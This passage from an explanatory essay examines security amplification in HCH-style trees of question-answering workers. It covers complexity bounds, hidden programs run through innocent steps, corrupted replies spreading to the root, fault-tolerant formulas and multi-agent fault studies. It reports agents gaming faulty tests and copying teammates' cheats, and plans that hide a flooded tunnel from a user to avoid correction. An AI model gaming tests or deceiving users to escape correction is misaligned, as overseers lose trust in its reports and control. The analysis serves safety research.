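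A comment on *Prize for probable problems* mentions that Ought, a research organisation, planned to study which tasks people could complete by splitting them up. This is close to Christiano's first experiment. The second experiment, which would test security, seems to have no published result, and discussion of meta-execution later almost stopped.

Even a successful result would have been hard to interpret, and Christiano expected that it would be difficult to tell whether meta-execution improved security. If 300 attempts to expose the workers to the forbidden idea all failed, the attackers might just not have been very good. To measure security as he defines it, experimenters would have the same attackers try to mislead a single worker and then the whole group, and would record how much longer the group holds out.

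## The argument that smaller questions are harder to attack

A defence that handles all three of Christiano's test cases could still fail against something nobody has thought of. In 2018 he outlined a more general reason why a group that splits up questions should be harder to attack than any of its members. His argument was that simple questions are safe, and that a group can answer a complex question without any worker reading something equally complex.

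Suppose complexity is a number, the simplest attack on one worker has a complexity of 40, and every piece of a question is at least one unit simpler than the question itself. A question with a complexity below 41 then splits into pieces below 40, which are all safe, so the simplest attack on the group has a complexity of at least 41. If the members of the group are themselves groups of this kind, the minimum rises to 42, and so on. Christiano hoped that after enough rounds, the simplest attack would be too complex for anyone to find.

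Splitting cannot go on for ever, because some questions are too simple to divide. Christiano called these foundational. If the simplest attack is itself a foundational question, no amount of splitting will remove it. The argument therefore has five premises:

1. Workers can answer questions by splitting them into pieces.
2. There is a suitable measure of complexity.
3. Above the foundational level, every piece is simpler than the question it came from.
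4. The foundational questions are safe.
5. A group behaves corrigibly if all its workers do.

Christiano presented these as things that somebody still had to establish.

### Questions can be split

Some skills are lost when questions are split into smaller ones, as the translation example showed. Christiano's answer was to keep splitting and accept the loss. This eventually leaves an impoverished worker, who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

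Whether that is good enough depends on whether such a worker is universal. A worker is universal if enough copies of it, suitably organised, can become arbitrarily capable instead of getting stuck at some level. A universal group can still lack knowledge, as long as it can learn what it needs from outside sources.

At 30 seconds per question, about 4,200 people could answer a billion questions in a year, and a computer could then look up the answers without needing the people. If the worker is universal, looking up enough of these answers in the right order would produce behaviour of any sophistication. Christiano called such a set of questions a core for reasoning. If people are universal at all, some core must exist, since it could include every question that a person can put into words in a lifetime, but nobody knows whether a small one exists. Christiano gave a 50% chance that amplification,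 if it works, would use an explicit core that researchers understand, and a 50% chance that it would use a messy one learned from people.

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguished two kinds of worker that readers of Christiano's work could easily confuse. A high-bandwidth worker spends between 15 minutes and a day on a question and reads as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth worker reads only messages from a fixed, finite set, including the replies to subquestions, and passes everything else on unread. A lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth worker, so anyone who doubts that a vast arrangement of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could do it.

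High-bandwidth workers make HCH attractive because they bring common sense to each question and tend to produce solutions that other people understand. But they can also read an attack and pass it on. Christiano's security argument requires low-bandwidth workers, but they give up most of these advantages. People would have to work out how to reason in explicit small steps, and the AI system would then learn those steps. Saunders warned against counting both the appeal of high-bandwidth workers and Christiano's optimism about low-bandwidth ones in HCH's favor, and became more nervous about the whole approach.

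Christiano played a game three times that gives some evidence that small steps can add up to a large task. Two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of an image that the judge cannot see. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If challenged, the debater says that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background, and so on down to a claim about a single pixel, which the judge may check. Christiano thought that an honest debater could win quite easily. He concluded that workers who each see very little could classify an image by following the same chain of claims upwards. But a debater who sees the whole picture already knows which ear to point at, whereas the workers would have to search for it. Three informal rounds are also weak evidence about harder images.

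More worryingly, splitting questions may destroy corrigibility itself. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argued that being helpful is a skill much like translation. To interpret a request, a person draws on a lifetime's knowledge of people, forms a picture of the requester, and weighs the request against the requester's values and need to stay in control. Most people cannot explain how they do this, so a worker who sees only fragments may lose the ability, take requests too literally and fail to notice when they are ambiguous. Consulting outside experts brings back the original problem, because large questions could corrupt the experts and small ones would not draw out all of their knowledge.

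Christiano replied that corrigibility demands less than this. Suppose someone asks an AI system to make money, and it hacks into a bank without realising that the person would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew that the person would otherwise correct it. A limited worker could therefore be corrigible while understanding people badly. He hoped to find a core that would stay corrigible and get better at understanding people as the group grew, though he did not expect it to understand them well at first.

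Wei Dai added a note to the post acknowledging the difference in usage. Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive, and gave Wei Dai half of the $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for points about how difficult it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces.

The narrower definition makes the premise easier to defend, but a system with good intentions is still of little use if it keeps hacking into banks. In the discussion below Wei Dai's post, Saunders suggested that workers who see a lot may be competent but vulnerable, while workers who see very little may have reliably good intentions but be incompetent. Saunders was unsure whether workers who see an amount in between would be both competent enough and secure enough.

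Training might help, since researchers could spend years teaching workers to detect ambiguity in small steps. Wei Dai doubted that this would differ much from writing a program and using people as "human transistors" to run it. Christiano thought it had two advantages over an ordinary program, because amplification could turn a correct procedure that is too slow to use into a fast model, and because even a person who reads only short messages can follow instructions that nobody knows how to write as code.

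### Complexity can be defined

Christiano measured a question's complexity by how unlikely someone is to ask it at random. He imagined listing all the strategies he could use to pick a question, except actively evil ones, and choosing one at random. For example, he could type a random string, ask about an event in his life, or divide all possible questions into a hierarchy and toss a coin at each branch.

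Half the time he picks a question at random, imagines a group answering it, and takes one of the subquestions that come up. He can pick the first question the same way, so the process sometimes goes several levels down. It stops at a directly chosen question half the time, at a subquestion of one a quarter of the time, at a subquestion of a subquestion an eighth of the time, and so on.

Let µ(*Q*) be the probability that this process produces the question *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is then

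*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability of drawing the question. A question that comes up once in 1,000 draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million draws has about 20. If each round of security amplification raised the complexity of the simplest attack by one bit, it would double the number of random questions someone would have to try, which is the kind of multiplication Christiano wanted.

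The definition also covers questions that someone picks by chance. If η(*Q*) is the probability of picking *Q*, the complexity of the whole process η is the largest value of

log(η(*Q*)/µ(*Q*))

for any question *Q*. For example, suppose a worker can phrase a message in 1,000 equally likely ways, each of which has a probability of one in a billion under µ. Each phrasing has a complexity of about 30 bits, but the random choice among them has only about 20, because η is a million times as large as µ for each one. Varying the wording at random therefore makes a message simpler in this sense. Christiano suggested that it might be better to ignore a small fraction ε of unusual cases, so that one rare phrasing does not determine the result.

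He wrote that there was "no way that this is the right definition to use". He expected a better definition to require that questions be connected as a small-set expander, a network in which most of the links from any small group of nodes lead outside the group. This would presumably help because a small family of strange questions could not then arise mainly from one another, so even strange subquestions would often have ordinary parents.

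Other problems would remain even with a different network. The argument depends heavily on excluding evil strategies, because a strategy of looking for the most damaging question would make attacks common and therefore simple. But a red team also looks for damaging questions, with good intentions. Whether its strategy is excluded could change the complexity of an attack considerably, and Christiano did not say where to draw the line.

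A more serious problem is that the definition measures how long a blind search would take, while a real adversary can learn from each attempt. The harmful 20-letter string from earlier probably has a complexity near 100 bits, because typing letters at random produces it with a probability of about 2^−94, but an adversary could work it out one letter at a time. High complexity protects a group only if partial attacks reveal nothing that helps the adversary find a complete one.

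### Splitting lowers complexity

The special strategy in µ makes it possible to prove that some subquestions are simpler than their parent questions. For example, a worker might ask "When did [a] happen?" while deciding whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Each of these parent questions gives a random process another way to reach the subquestion.

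Let *Q*′ be the subquestion and *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on its possible parents, and suppose that every question has *N* subquestions. The special strategy comes into play half the time. It picks the parent *Q*ᵢ with probability µ(*Q*ᵢ), and then picks *Q*′ from that parent's subquestions with probability 1/*N*. Adding up all the parents gives

µ(*Q*′) ≥ ½ × (1/*N*) × Σ µ(*Q*ᵢ) = Σ µ(*Q*ᵢ) / 2*N*.

The subquestion is simpler than a particular parent *Q* if µ(*Q*′) is greater than µ(*Q*). The inequality guarantees this whenever

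µ(*Q*) / Σ µ(*Q*ᵢ) < 1/(2*N*).

*Q* must account for less than 1/(2*N*) of the combined probability of all the parents. If this holds for every parent, someone who sees only the subquestion has less than a 1/(2*N*) chance of guessing which parent it came from. With 16 subquestions per question, the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

Suppose *Q*′ has 64 equally likely parents, each with probability *m*. Their combined probability is 64*m*, and dividing by 32 shows that *Q*′ has a probability of at least 2*m*. It is at least twice as likely as any of its parents, so its complexity is at least one bit lower. With other numbers of parents, the guarantee changes as follows:

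| Equally likely parents | Guaranteed complexity of the subquestion (*N* = 16) |
|---|---|
| 1 | at most 5 bits above its parent |
| 32 | no higher than its parents |
| 64 | at least 1 bit lower |
| 1,024 | at least 5 bits lower |
| about 1 million | at least 15 bits lower |

Christiano expected the real situation to be better than these figures suggest. A subquestion that is much simpler than its parent will often be likely under the other strategies in µ, whatever its parents are. And if the original question is itself chosen at random from many, the subquestion has more possible parents.

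However, the condition conflicts with what a worker needs to give a good answer. "What does a tram line cost to maintain?" could come from thousands of parent questions, but the answer will be vague. Adding that the line is in a hilly port of 300,000 people that floods every spring would allow a better answer, but would also nearly identify the city. Meta-execution eases the conflict by putting such details behind pointers, so that the worker reads only "a city [c]". But somebody still has to decide which details matter, and any worker who follows all the pointers will have reconstructed the parent question.

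The condition gets stricter as the number of subquestions grows. If each question led to 1,000 subquestions, each subquestion would have to leave at least 2,000 equally likely possibilities for its parent question, which means discarding about 11 bits of information about the parent.

A good average is also not enough, because an adversary chooses the original question. A subquestion with a single parent can be up to 5 bits more complex than its parent, so a chain of four such subquestions could add 20 bits. A 25-bit question, which looks safe for a worker who fails only at 40 bits, might then lead to a 45-bit attack. Ruling this out would require showing that every question above the foundational level splits properly, including those an adversary has designed to split badly.

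The condition is hardest to satisfy for the most common parents. If one parent accounts for half of the combined probability, the subquestion may be up to 4 bits more complex than that parent, although it will be simpler than any parent with less than 1/32 of the total. These exceptions are less dangerous than they seem because common questions are the easiest to test in advance.

### Simple questions are safe

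Christiano then estimated how many random questions someone would have to sample before finding an attack on a careful person. He imagined a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist whom colleagues had briefed on every danger they could think of.

Someone who comes up with a question every 30 seconds, for 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. Christiano guessed that people making some effort to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as a random process would. At a factor of 50, ten people could do the equivalent of 100 million random draws in a year. He thought a red team could easily do this alongside the collection of training data. He would be surprised if the team found an attack on a careful worker, and suspected that the worker could be strengthened if it did.

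Even if testing found no attacks, some doubt would remain. If a harmful question has a probability of one in 100 million, then 100 million random draws have only a 63% chance of including it, and it takes 300 million to reach 95%. The factor of 50 is a guess about attacks that nobody has seen, and it could be much too high for unfamiliar attacks. Testers must also recognise an attack, which is easy if the worker starts shouting, but a worker who has quietly decided to mislead people may give an ordinary answer to the test question.

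Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions (27 bits) not to contain an attack, and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰ (100 bits). He did not know where in this range attacks would begin to appear, and it spans 73 bits, or a factor of 10²².

These numbers also limit how much a worker can read. Because probabilities add up to at most 1, no more than 100 million questions can each have a probability of one in 100 million or higher. A worker who answers only questions of up to 27 bits therefore has at most 100 million of them to deal with. Saunders worked out what sets of these sizes would contain:

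| What the worker reads | About 10⁸ possible inputs | About 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The figures for typical English are higher because most combinations of words never occur, but they depend on each word carrying only about 2.6 bits of information, which seems optimistic for unusual text. Short formulas such as "a person [e] and a property [f]" might fit into the smaller set, but a paragraph explaining a tram project would not fit into either set.

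Testing a model that imitates the worker would be much faster than testing a person. At 1,000 questions per second, a model could answer 100 million in just over a day. But 10³⁰ questions would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years, so testing every question is possible only near the lower end of the range. Beyond that, designers would need some understanding of why the worker is safe.

This premise is in tension with the first, because limiting workers to fewer and simpler questions makes it easier to check that all the questions are safe but less likely that the workers are universal. The argument needs a core small enough to check and large enough for the workers to be universal, and neither Christiano nor his critics identified one. Christiano thought that if no such core exists, it might still be possible to use high-bandwidth workers and remove the vulnerabilities from the distilled model by other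 means, such as the verification and transparency methods mentioned earlier.

### A group of corrigible workers is corrigible

Even if all the other premises hold and no worker ever reads anything harmful, the group could still do harm. As Christiano wrote in his discussion with Wei Dai, "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." He described two ways this could happen, and critics added a third that defeats the complexity argument more directly.

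In a comment on *Prize for probable problems*, Eric Langlois pointed out that meta-execution can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, and can run any program. One pointer can refer to the contents of the tape and another to the current position. A worker might then receive the question "The symbol is 1, and the rule [r] applies. What replaces it?", look up the rule and correctly answer "0". After enough such steps, the workers have run a program hidden in the input, and its result could become the group's answer.

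No worker has misbehaved or read anything suspicious. Each piece is also extremely simple, such as replacing a 1 with a 0. The harm lies in how the steps fit together, so the measure of complexity doesn't detect it.

This could happen even if the workers did not set out to run programs. Langlois compared the danger to return-oriented programming, an attack on computers that are protected against foreign code. The attacker strings together fragments of programs already on the machine to carry out a new computation. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of systems that can unexpectedly run any program, concludes that almost any sufficiently complex system has this ability unless its designers take care to prevent it. Langlois suspected that any group capable of answering general questions would have it too.

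The ability to run any program is not harmful in itself, since a person with a pencil and enough paper has it too. A careful person asked to work through a program that prints "transfer all the money" will report that output without transferring anything. Web browsers constantly run programs written by strangers, and stay reasonably safe by restricting what those programs can reach. The danger depends on whether the result of a hidden program can pass for the group's own judgement. Langlois's argument shows that limiting what each worker reads is not enough to rule this out, though it does not prove that it can happen.

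Saunders added that smaller questions may even make the group less secure, although they make each worker more secure. Designers may have to accept that the group can run any program, and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or seldom work. Someone who reads the whole input might notice that it contains instructions for producing sabotage, but a worker who sees only one symbol and one rule cannot.

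Yudkowsky raised a similar objection that did not depend on an adversary. He argued that if you trained many good people to operate the parts of a Turing machine, and none of them understood the program, their goodness would not influence what the program did. Even if they were free to depart from the rules, they would not know when to. He called such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

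Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but he argued that harmful behaviour results from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search for whatever scores best on some goal. He planned to start with workers who do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. This makes the premise more plausible for a group that is only answering a question. It helps less against an input that supplies its own program, unless the workers can recognise harmful optimisation from a single step.

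#### Patterns that spread

Harmful optimisation can arise without anyone writing a program for it. Workers reuse one another's answers, phrases and methods, and some of these spread more readily than others. If each use of a way of arguing leads to 1.1 further uses on average, its use will grow almost 14,000-fold over 100 rounds, whereas at 0.9 it will practically disappear. The patterns that survive are the ones workers tend to repeat, whether or not they are true or helpful. Christiano worried that such patterns could eventually become powerful agents pursuing goals that no worker has.

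An adversary could help this process along. Another comment on *Prize for probable problems* describes hypothetical inputs that make early assistants better at their immediate task while slightly distorting their picture of the world. In this scenario, the assistants start a communist revolution after many more rounds of amplification. Tests on the early assistants might show only the improvement at their task.

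Christiano thought this problem was probably solvable, because reliability and security amplification can be applied to groups as well as individuals. For instance, several groups could work on the same question and outvote one that a harmful pattern had taken over, unless the same pattern had spread in most of them. He said that he found the subject confusing and that the tools for analysing it did not yet exist.

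#### Harmful plans made of innocent steps

A group can also assemble a harmful search out of reasonable questions. In Christiano's example, a worker asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. The worker then asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" This second question sets off a search for whatever best satisfies the description, which is bound to be incomplete.

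Suppose the description says that the user wants a new tram line as soon as possible. The fastest plan may involve not telling the user about a flooded tunnel, because they would stop the work if they knew. The worker who produces this plan is only answering the question, and the worker who asked it never wanted to deceive anyone.

Saunders wondered whether the trouble arises only when the second worker understands the user better than the first did, and can therefore predict that the user would object to the description. Christiano thought the question was unsafe however good the description was and however gently the group optimised. He recommended asking "Given that my best guess about the user's values is [v], what should I do?" This wording makes clear that [v] is a guess about a real person, who can be consulted and may correct it. A worker asked only for the best plan according to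 [v] has no reason to include a check on whether [v] is right.

Workers have to take the same care with every subquestion. For example, a worker should ask for a fast way to make the user some toast, along with its advantages and drawbacks, rather than for the fastest way. This is safer because the same worker who thinks of a method also considers what might be wrong with it. If a chain of reasoning leads to making sure that a meddlesome human cannot interfere, the worker should recognise that something has gone wrong. Christiano expected that a group working this way would need a larger tree to perform equally well, though he hoped that the distilled model would be hardly any slower.

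Besides being sensible, workers therefore need to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, including kinds that look harmless at every step. Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage this already, but his optimism rested mainly on future progress in understanding corrigibility. In a reply to Stuart Armstrong (2018), who wrote *The limits of corrigibility*, he agreed that any useful concept of this kind "has definitely not been pinned down yet", and that no known training method would ensure it.

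Work on systems with explicit goals has made some progress since then. Nayebi (2025) proposes giving an agent five objectives: deferring to people, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing its task. The weights are so unequal that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one, so hiding the flooded tunnel would never be worth it, however much time it saved. Nayebi proves safety guarantees that extend to agents that create other agents, even if they have learned each objective only approximately.

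This addresses the danger of a plan that gains speed by avoiding correction. But the theorem concerns agents that weigh all five objectives when they act. A low-bandwidth worker who sees "a plan [p]" and is asked whether it is faster than "a plan [q]" cannot know that one of them involves a lie. Other workers would have to check each plan for deception, and the group would have to make sure their warnings reached whoever made the final choice.

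## What one hijacked worker can do to the whole tree

How much damage a corrupted worker can do depends on its position in the tree. If a tree has ten subquestions per worker and four levels below the root, each leaf (a worker who asks no subquestions) supplies one of 10,000 basic answers. When the tree is choosing between two transit designs, a false maintenance estimate from one leaf makes one premise wrong. A corrupted root can ignore all ten replies it receives, including warnings that a design is harmful, and recommend either design.

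No arrangement of the workers below can stop a hijacked top worker from changing the tree's answer. *Circuits Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Efremenko, Haeupler and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about circuits. If an adversary can make a component output anything, one fault defeats any circuit, because the adversary can flip the output of the last component. As with random failures, something more reliable than a worker has to make the last comparison.

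Random failures seldom hit the root, which is one of 11,111 workers. They usually hit leaves, which make up about 90% of the tree. But in an ordinary HCH tree the root reads the whole question, so an attack hidden in the question reaches the most powerful worker first. Meta-execution reduces this exposure by giving the root a short message with pointers instead. The root still has to read replies, though, and a corrupted worker may have written one of them.

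### When an answer becomes an attack

A worker's answer is an input to its parent, the worker above it. A worker that turns malicious by chance can therefore write a reply designed to corrupt its parent, which can then do the same to its own parent, so one random failure near the bottom of the tree can become an attack higher up. Christiano's argument about small questions offers little protection because his measure of complexity leaves out actively evil ways of choosing a question, and a corrupted worker chooses its words that way.

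Let *h* be the probability that a malicious reply corrupts the worker who reads it, and let ε again be the probability that a worker fails by chance. If workers at one level are corrupted with a small probability *r*, a worker on the level above, who reads ten replies, is corrupted with a probability of approximately

ε + 10*hr*.

Corruption dies out on its way up if *h* is below one in ten, and multiplies if *h* is higher. With a random failure rate of one in 100,000, the root's chance of being corrupted is as follows:

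| Chance that a malicious reply corrupts its reader (*h*) | Four levels below the root | Eight levels below the root |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 10% | 0.005% | 0.009% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 97% |
| 100% | 10.5% | practically 100% |

In these figures, each malicious reply succeeds or fails independently. But the workers in the tree are copies, so a reply that corrupts one will probably corrupt others in similar situations, and a saboteur who knows one such reply may succeed almost every time.

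Redundancy can make matters worse if the workers count the votes themselves. A worker who receives three replies to each of ten subquestions reads 30 replies, which lowers the threshold for *h* from one in ten to one in 30. If three copies of the parent share these replies, one malicious reply can corrupt all three. The earlier calculation, in which the next level outvotes a failed copy, holds only if reading a bad reply is harmless. A program could discard minority replies before any worker saw them, but only if the majority replies matched exactly.

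### Formulas with faulty gates

The closest exact theory concerns formulas, the tree-shaped circuits from the discussion of voting. They consist of AND gates, which output 1 only if all their inputs are 1, and OR gates, which output 1 if at least one input is 1. Kleitman, Leighton and Ma asked how to build a reliable circuit if a few AND gates are mislabeled as OR gates and vice versa. Such a swap is a special case of a short-circuit fault, in which a gate outputs one of its inputs.

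The adversary knows the formula and its input, and chooses which gates are faulty and which input each faulty gate passes on. It can corrupt only a limited proportion of the gates on any path from an input to the output. Without some such limit, it could control every gate on a path and make the output equal the input at the bottom of that path.

*Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Kalai, Lewko and Rao) shows how to convert any formula into one that still gives the right output when just under 1/6 of the gates on every path are faulty. This requires gates with three inputs. With two inputs, the method's limit is 1/10. *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* (Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues, 2018) raises the limit to just under 1/5 while keeping the new formula's size polynomial in the old one's. It also proves that no general method can reach 1/5 unless the size grows exponentially.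 Von Neumann studied random faults instead, and circuits built to handle those may fail if an adversary places a single fault at the output.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a formula that computes *x* AND *y*. Suppose a five-level tree of AND gates replaces the single gate. The path from the output to each of the tree's 32 inputs has five turns, each left or right. The designer connects an input to *x* if most of the turns on its path are left, and to *y* if most are right.

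If *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, the output should be 0, and it will be as long as no path has more than two faulty gates. Consider the path down from the output that turns left at every working gate and follows the short circuit at every faulty one. At least three of its five turns are left, so it ends at *x*. Every gate on this path outputs 0, because a faulty gate copies the 0 from below and a working AND gate outputs 0 if any of its inputs is 0. The same argument with right turns covers the case where only *y* is 0. If *x* and *y* are both 1, every gate outputs 1, whether or not it is faulty.

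Here too, the number of faulty gates that can be tolerated depends on their position. The limit is two per path, so all 24 gates on the two lowest levels can be faulty at once without affecting the output. Near the output, three faulty gates are enough to reach that limit.

Formulas that mix AND and OR gates need a more general method. Kalai and colleagues rely on Karchmer and Wigderson's discovery that a formula is equivalent to a conversation between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has an input for which the formula outputs 0, Bob has one for which it outputs 1, and they look for a place where their inputs differ. They start at the output gate and work down. At an AND gate, Alice chooses a branch whose value is 0 for her input, and at an OR gate, Bob chooses a branch whose value is 1 for his. At the bottom, they reach a place where their inputs differ. A short-circuited gate corresponds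 to a message that an adversary has altered, where the sender can see the alteration.

To repair the conversation, Kalai and colleagues let Alice and Bob also send a message that means "go back". An altered message sets them back by at most two steps, and an unaltered one gains at least one step. A formula with *d* levels needs up to 2*d* messages if the two take turns. If the adversary can alter *e* messages from each of them, 2*d* + 6*e* messages are enough, because the 2*d* + 4*e* unaltered ones make up for the 4*e* steps lost. Turning this longer conversation back into a formula gives one that tolerates a fraction

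*e* / (2*d* + 6*e*)

of faulty gates on every path, which approaches 1/6 as *e* grows.

Polynomial growth can still be enormous. By this construction, a formula that tolerates faults in 10% of the gates on each path has five times as many levels, with three inputs per gate, so its size may reach about the eighth power of the original. At 15%, it may reach the 32nd power. Tolerating fewer faults requires much less growth. Efremenko and colleagues proved that near-linear growth is enough to tolerate faults in 1/51 of the gates on every path, if each gate's output can feed several others. Sharing replies similarly reduced the extra work that redundancy adds to an HCH tree.

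### Why one fifth is the limit

Braverman and colleagues reached 1/5 by having each message point back to the sender's last unaltered message, so that one message that gets through confirms all the sender's earlier ones. But at 1/5, an adversary can make two different situations look identical.

Suppose the conversation lasts *r* rounds and the adversary can alter *r*/5 of each party's messages. During the first 2*r*/5 rounds, one party, say Alice, sends at most half the messages. The adversary alters all of hers so that she seems to have a different input, one for which Bob gives the same replies whether his input is *y* or *y*′. If the conversation is short, such a pair must exist, because Bob has more possible inputs than there are ways these rounds can go. After these rounds, Alice has learned nothing about which of the two inputs Bob has.

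The adversary then makes Bob's next *r*/5 messages fit *y* and the following *r*/5 fit *y*′. It only has to alter the second batch if Bob holds *y*, or the first if he holds *y*′. Alice sees the same conversation in both cases, but they require different answers, so she must be wrong in one of them. If Bob speaks more often than this, Alice has at most *r*/5 messages left after the opening, and the adversary can use a similar trick to confuse Bob. The argument fails only if the conversation is far longer, which corresponds to an exponentially larger formula.

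### Why workers are harder to contain than gates

A formula can compute the right output even if an adversary sees everything and short-circuits almost a fifth of the gates on every path. But a short-circuited gate has much less freedom than a corrupted worker, because it can only output the value of one of its inputs. A corrupted root can lie even when it receives ten truthful and unanimous replies, but a faulty output gate is harmless whenever its inputs agree.

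The formula's designer also decides in advance how all the gates connect, whereas a worker in an HCH tree chooses its own subquestions. A corrupted worker can therefore ask questions whose truthful answers are misleading. It can also attack the workers below it, but because it already controls what its own branch reports, this gains it little unless other branches use those workers' replies.

Every value in a formula is 0 or 1, and a gate's inputs determine its correct output. The construction for *x* AND *y* relies on many inputs carrying exactly the same value, whereas good answers from workers often differ.

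The most damaging difference between a tree of workers and a formula is that faults can spread in the tree. A hijacked worker's output can hijack the worker that reads it, so an attack that succeeds at every step corrupts the whole path from a leaf to the root. No formula can tolerate faults at every gate on such a path. In a formula, a gate's inputs never make it faulty, so it is reasonable to assume that the adversary controls only a fraction of each path.

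### What a fixed answer format would recover

Stricter rules about what workers may write would restore some of these conditions. Suppose every reply must be "yes" or "no", and a program discards anything else. A corrupted worker can still lie, but it can't fit a persuasive argument or hidden instructions into its reply. Ten such replies have only 1,024 possible combinations, so a designer could test how the parent responds to every combination for a given question. A program could also count the votes before the parent saw the result.

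This protection weakens as replies get longer. A whole number from 0 to 999 carries about 10 bits, so ten of them carry about 100 bits, the size at which Christiano felt "pretty unsafe" about assuming that no attack existed. If one of the ten workers is corrupted, it controls only its own 10 bits, or 1,000 possible replies. But if the parent asks it 20 yes-or-no questions, it can choose among about a million combinations of answers. If the parent lets it spell out a text one letter at a time, it controls everything the text says.

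To stop workers from inventing values, a program would also have to reject any answer that does not match one of the replies from below. A root that received ten votes for the same transit design could then recommend only that design. However, workers could no longer combine answers, which is most of what they do in an HCH tree. For example, the worker who handles costs has to turn four different replies into a judgement that none of them contains. A program could add up the money, but it could not decide how much disruption a saving is worth.

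A strict format also prevents honest workers from saying that they have no answer or that the question rests on a mistake. Allowing "unsure" as a third answer would help, though a corrupted worker could use it to stall.

Even a reply in the correct format may be useless. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of language-model agents more than 29,000 times across 100 tasks and disrupted the messages between agents in 15,882 of those runs. Among the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% showed no immediate sign of a problem. The share was 76.2% when messages were missing part of their content, because such messages can look valid. These were accidental faults, and a worker that wants to mislead its parent should be at least as hard to detect.

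### Groups with a faulty member

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much harm one bad agent does in groups with different structures. It compared six systems of two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. In two of the systems the agents worked in a chain, in two they talked as equals, and in two a higher-level agent reviewed the others' work. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging which of two texts was better. One agent in each group made hidden errors without the others knowing.

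Performance fell by 23.7% in the chains, 10.5% in the flat groups and 5.5% in the hierarchies. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the higher-level agent, which saw several versions of the answer and could recognise a bad one. But the faulty agent never gave the final answer. In the hierarchies it was a debater or a problem solver, and an honest judge or critic made the final decision. The result therefore supports having an honest root compare several answers, but the experiment did not test a corrupted root.

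In a smaller test, two of the systems scored 25.3 and 22.0 on the coding problems when the faulty agent assigned the tasks, compared with 29.3 and 26.8 when it wrote the code. The differences are modest, but they fit the expectation that a faulty agent does more damage if others take instructions from it.

Huang and colleagues also tried two repairs. One encouraged every agent to challenge the messages it received, and the other added an inspector agent that read and corrected all messages. In a chain of three agents, hidden errors cut the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two repairs together brought it back to 75.0. However, the inspector was always honest, and an agent that reads and rewrites every message would be an attractive target for an attack.

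Zhou and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking. When there were faults in the messages, flat groups succeeded on 53.0% of tasks, chains on 3.3% and hierarchies on 3.2%. Nearly all of the difference came from faults that affected evidence on its way to the agent that checked the work or made the decision. That agent could often get the same evidence by another route in a flat group, but usually not in a chain or hierarchy.

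The two studies are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the deciding agent has a second, unaffected source, not on whether the structure is called a hierarchy. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, attempts to recover lost evidence worked as long as one route stayed intact and failed when the same fault reached every route. Changing a chain or hierarchy into a flat group rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, while changing the language model rescued at most 4.5%. A plain HCH tree has only one route from each leaf to the root, so it needs redundancy to provide a second.

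### Cheating that spreads

Both studies measured whether the group got the right result. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured whether misbehaviour itself spreads from one agent to another. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution fails. Agents had instructions not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

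Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents can copy a cheat even after it has been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the record still showed them, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read it cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat tells other agents that cheating is allowed, and that even a rejected one shows them how to do it. An HCH tree would have the same weakness if parents read bad replies before discarding them.

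To test how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one agent always cheated and 64 others were always honest. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On a second problem, none of the remaining agents cheated in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

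It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings or for other Claude models. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

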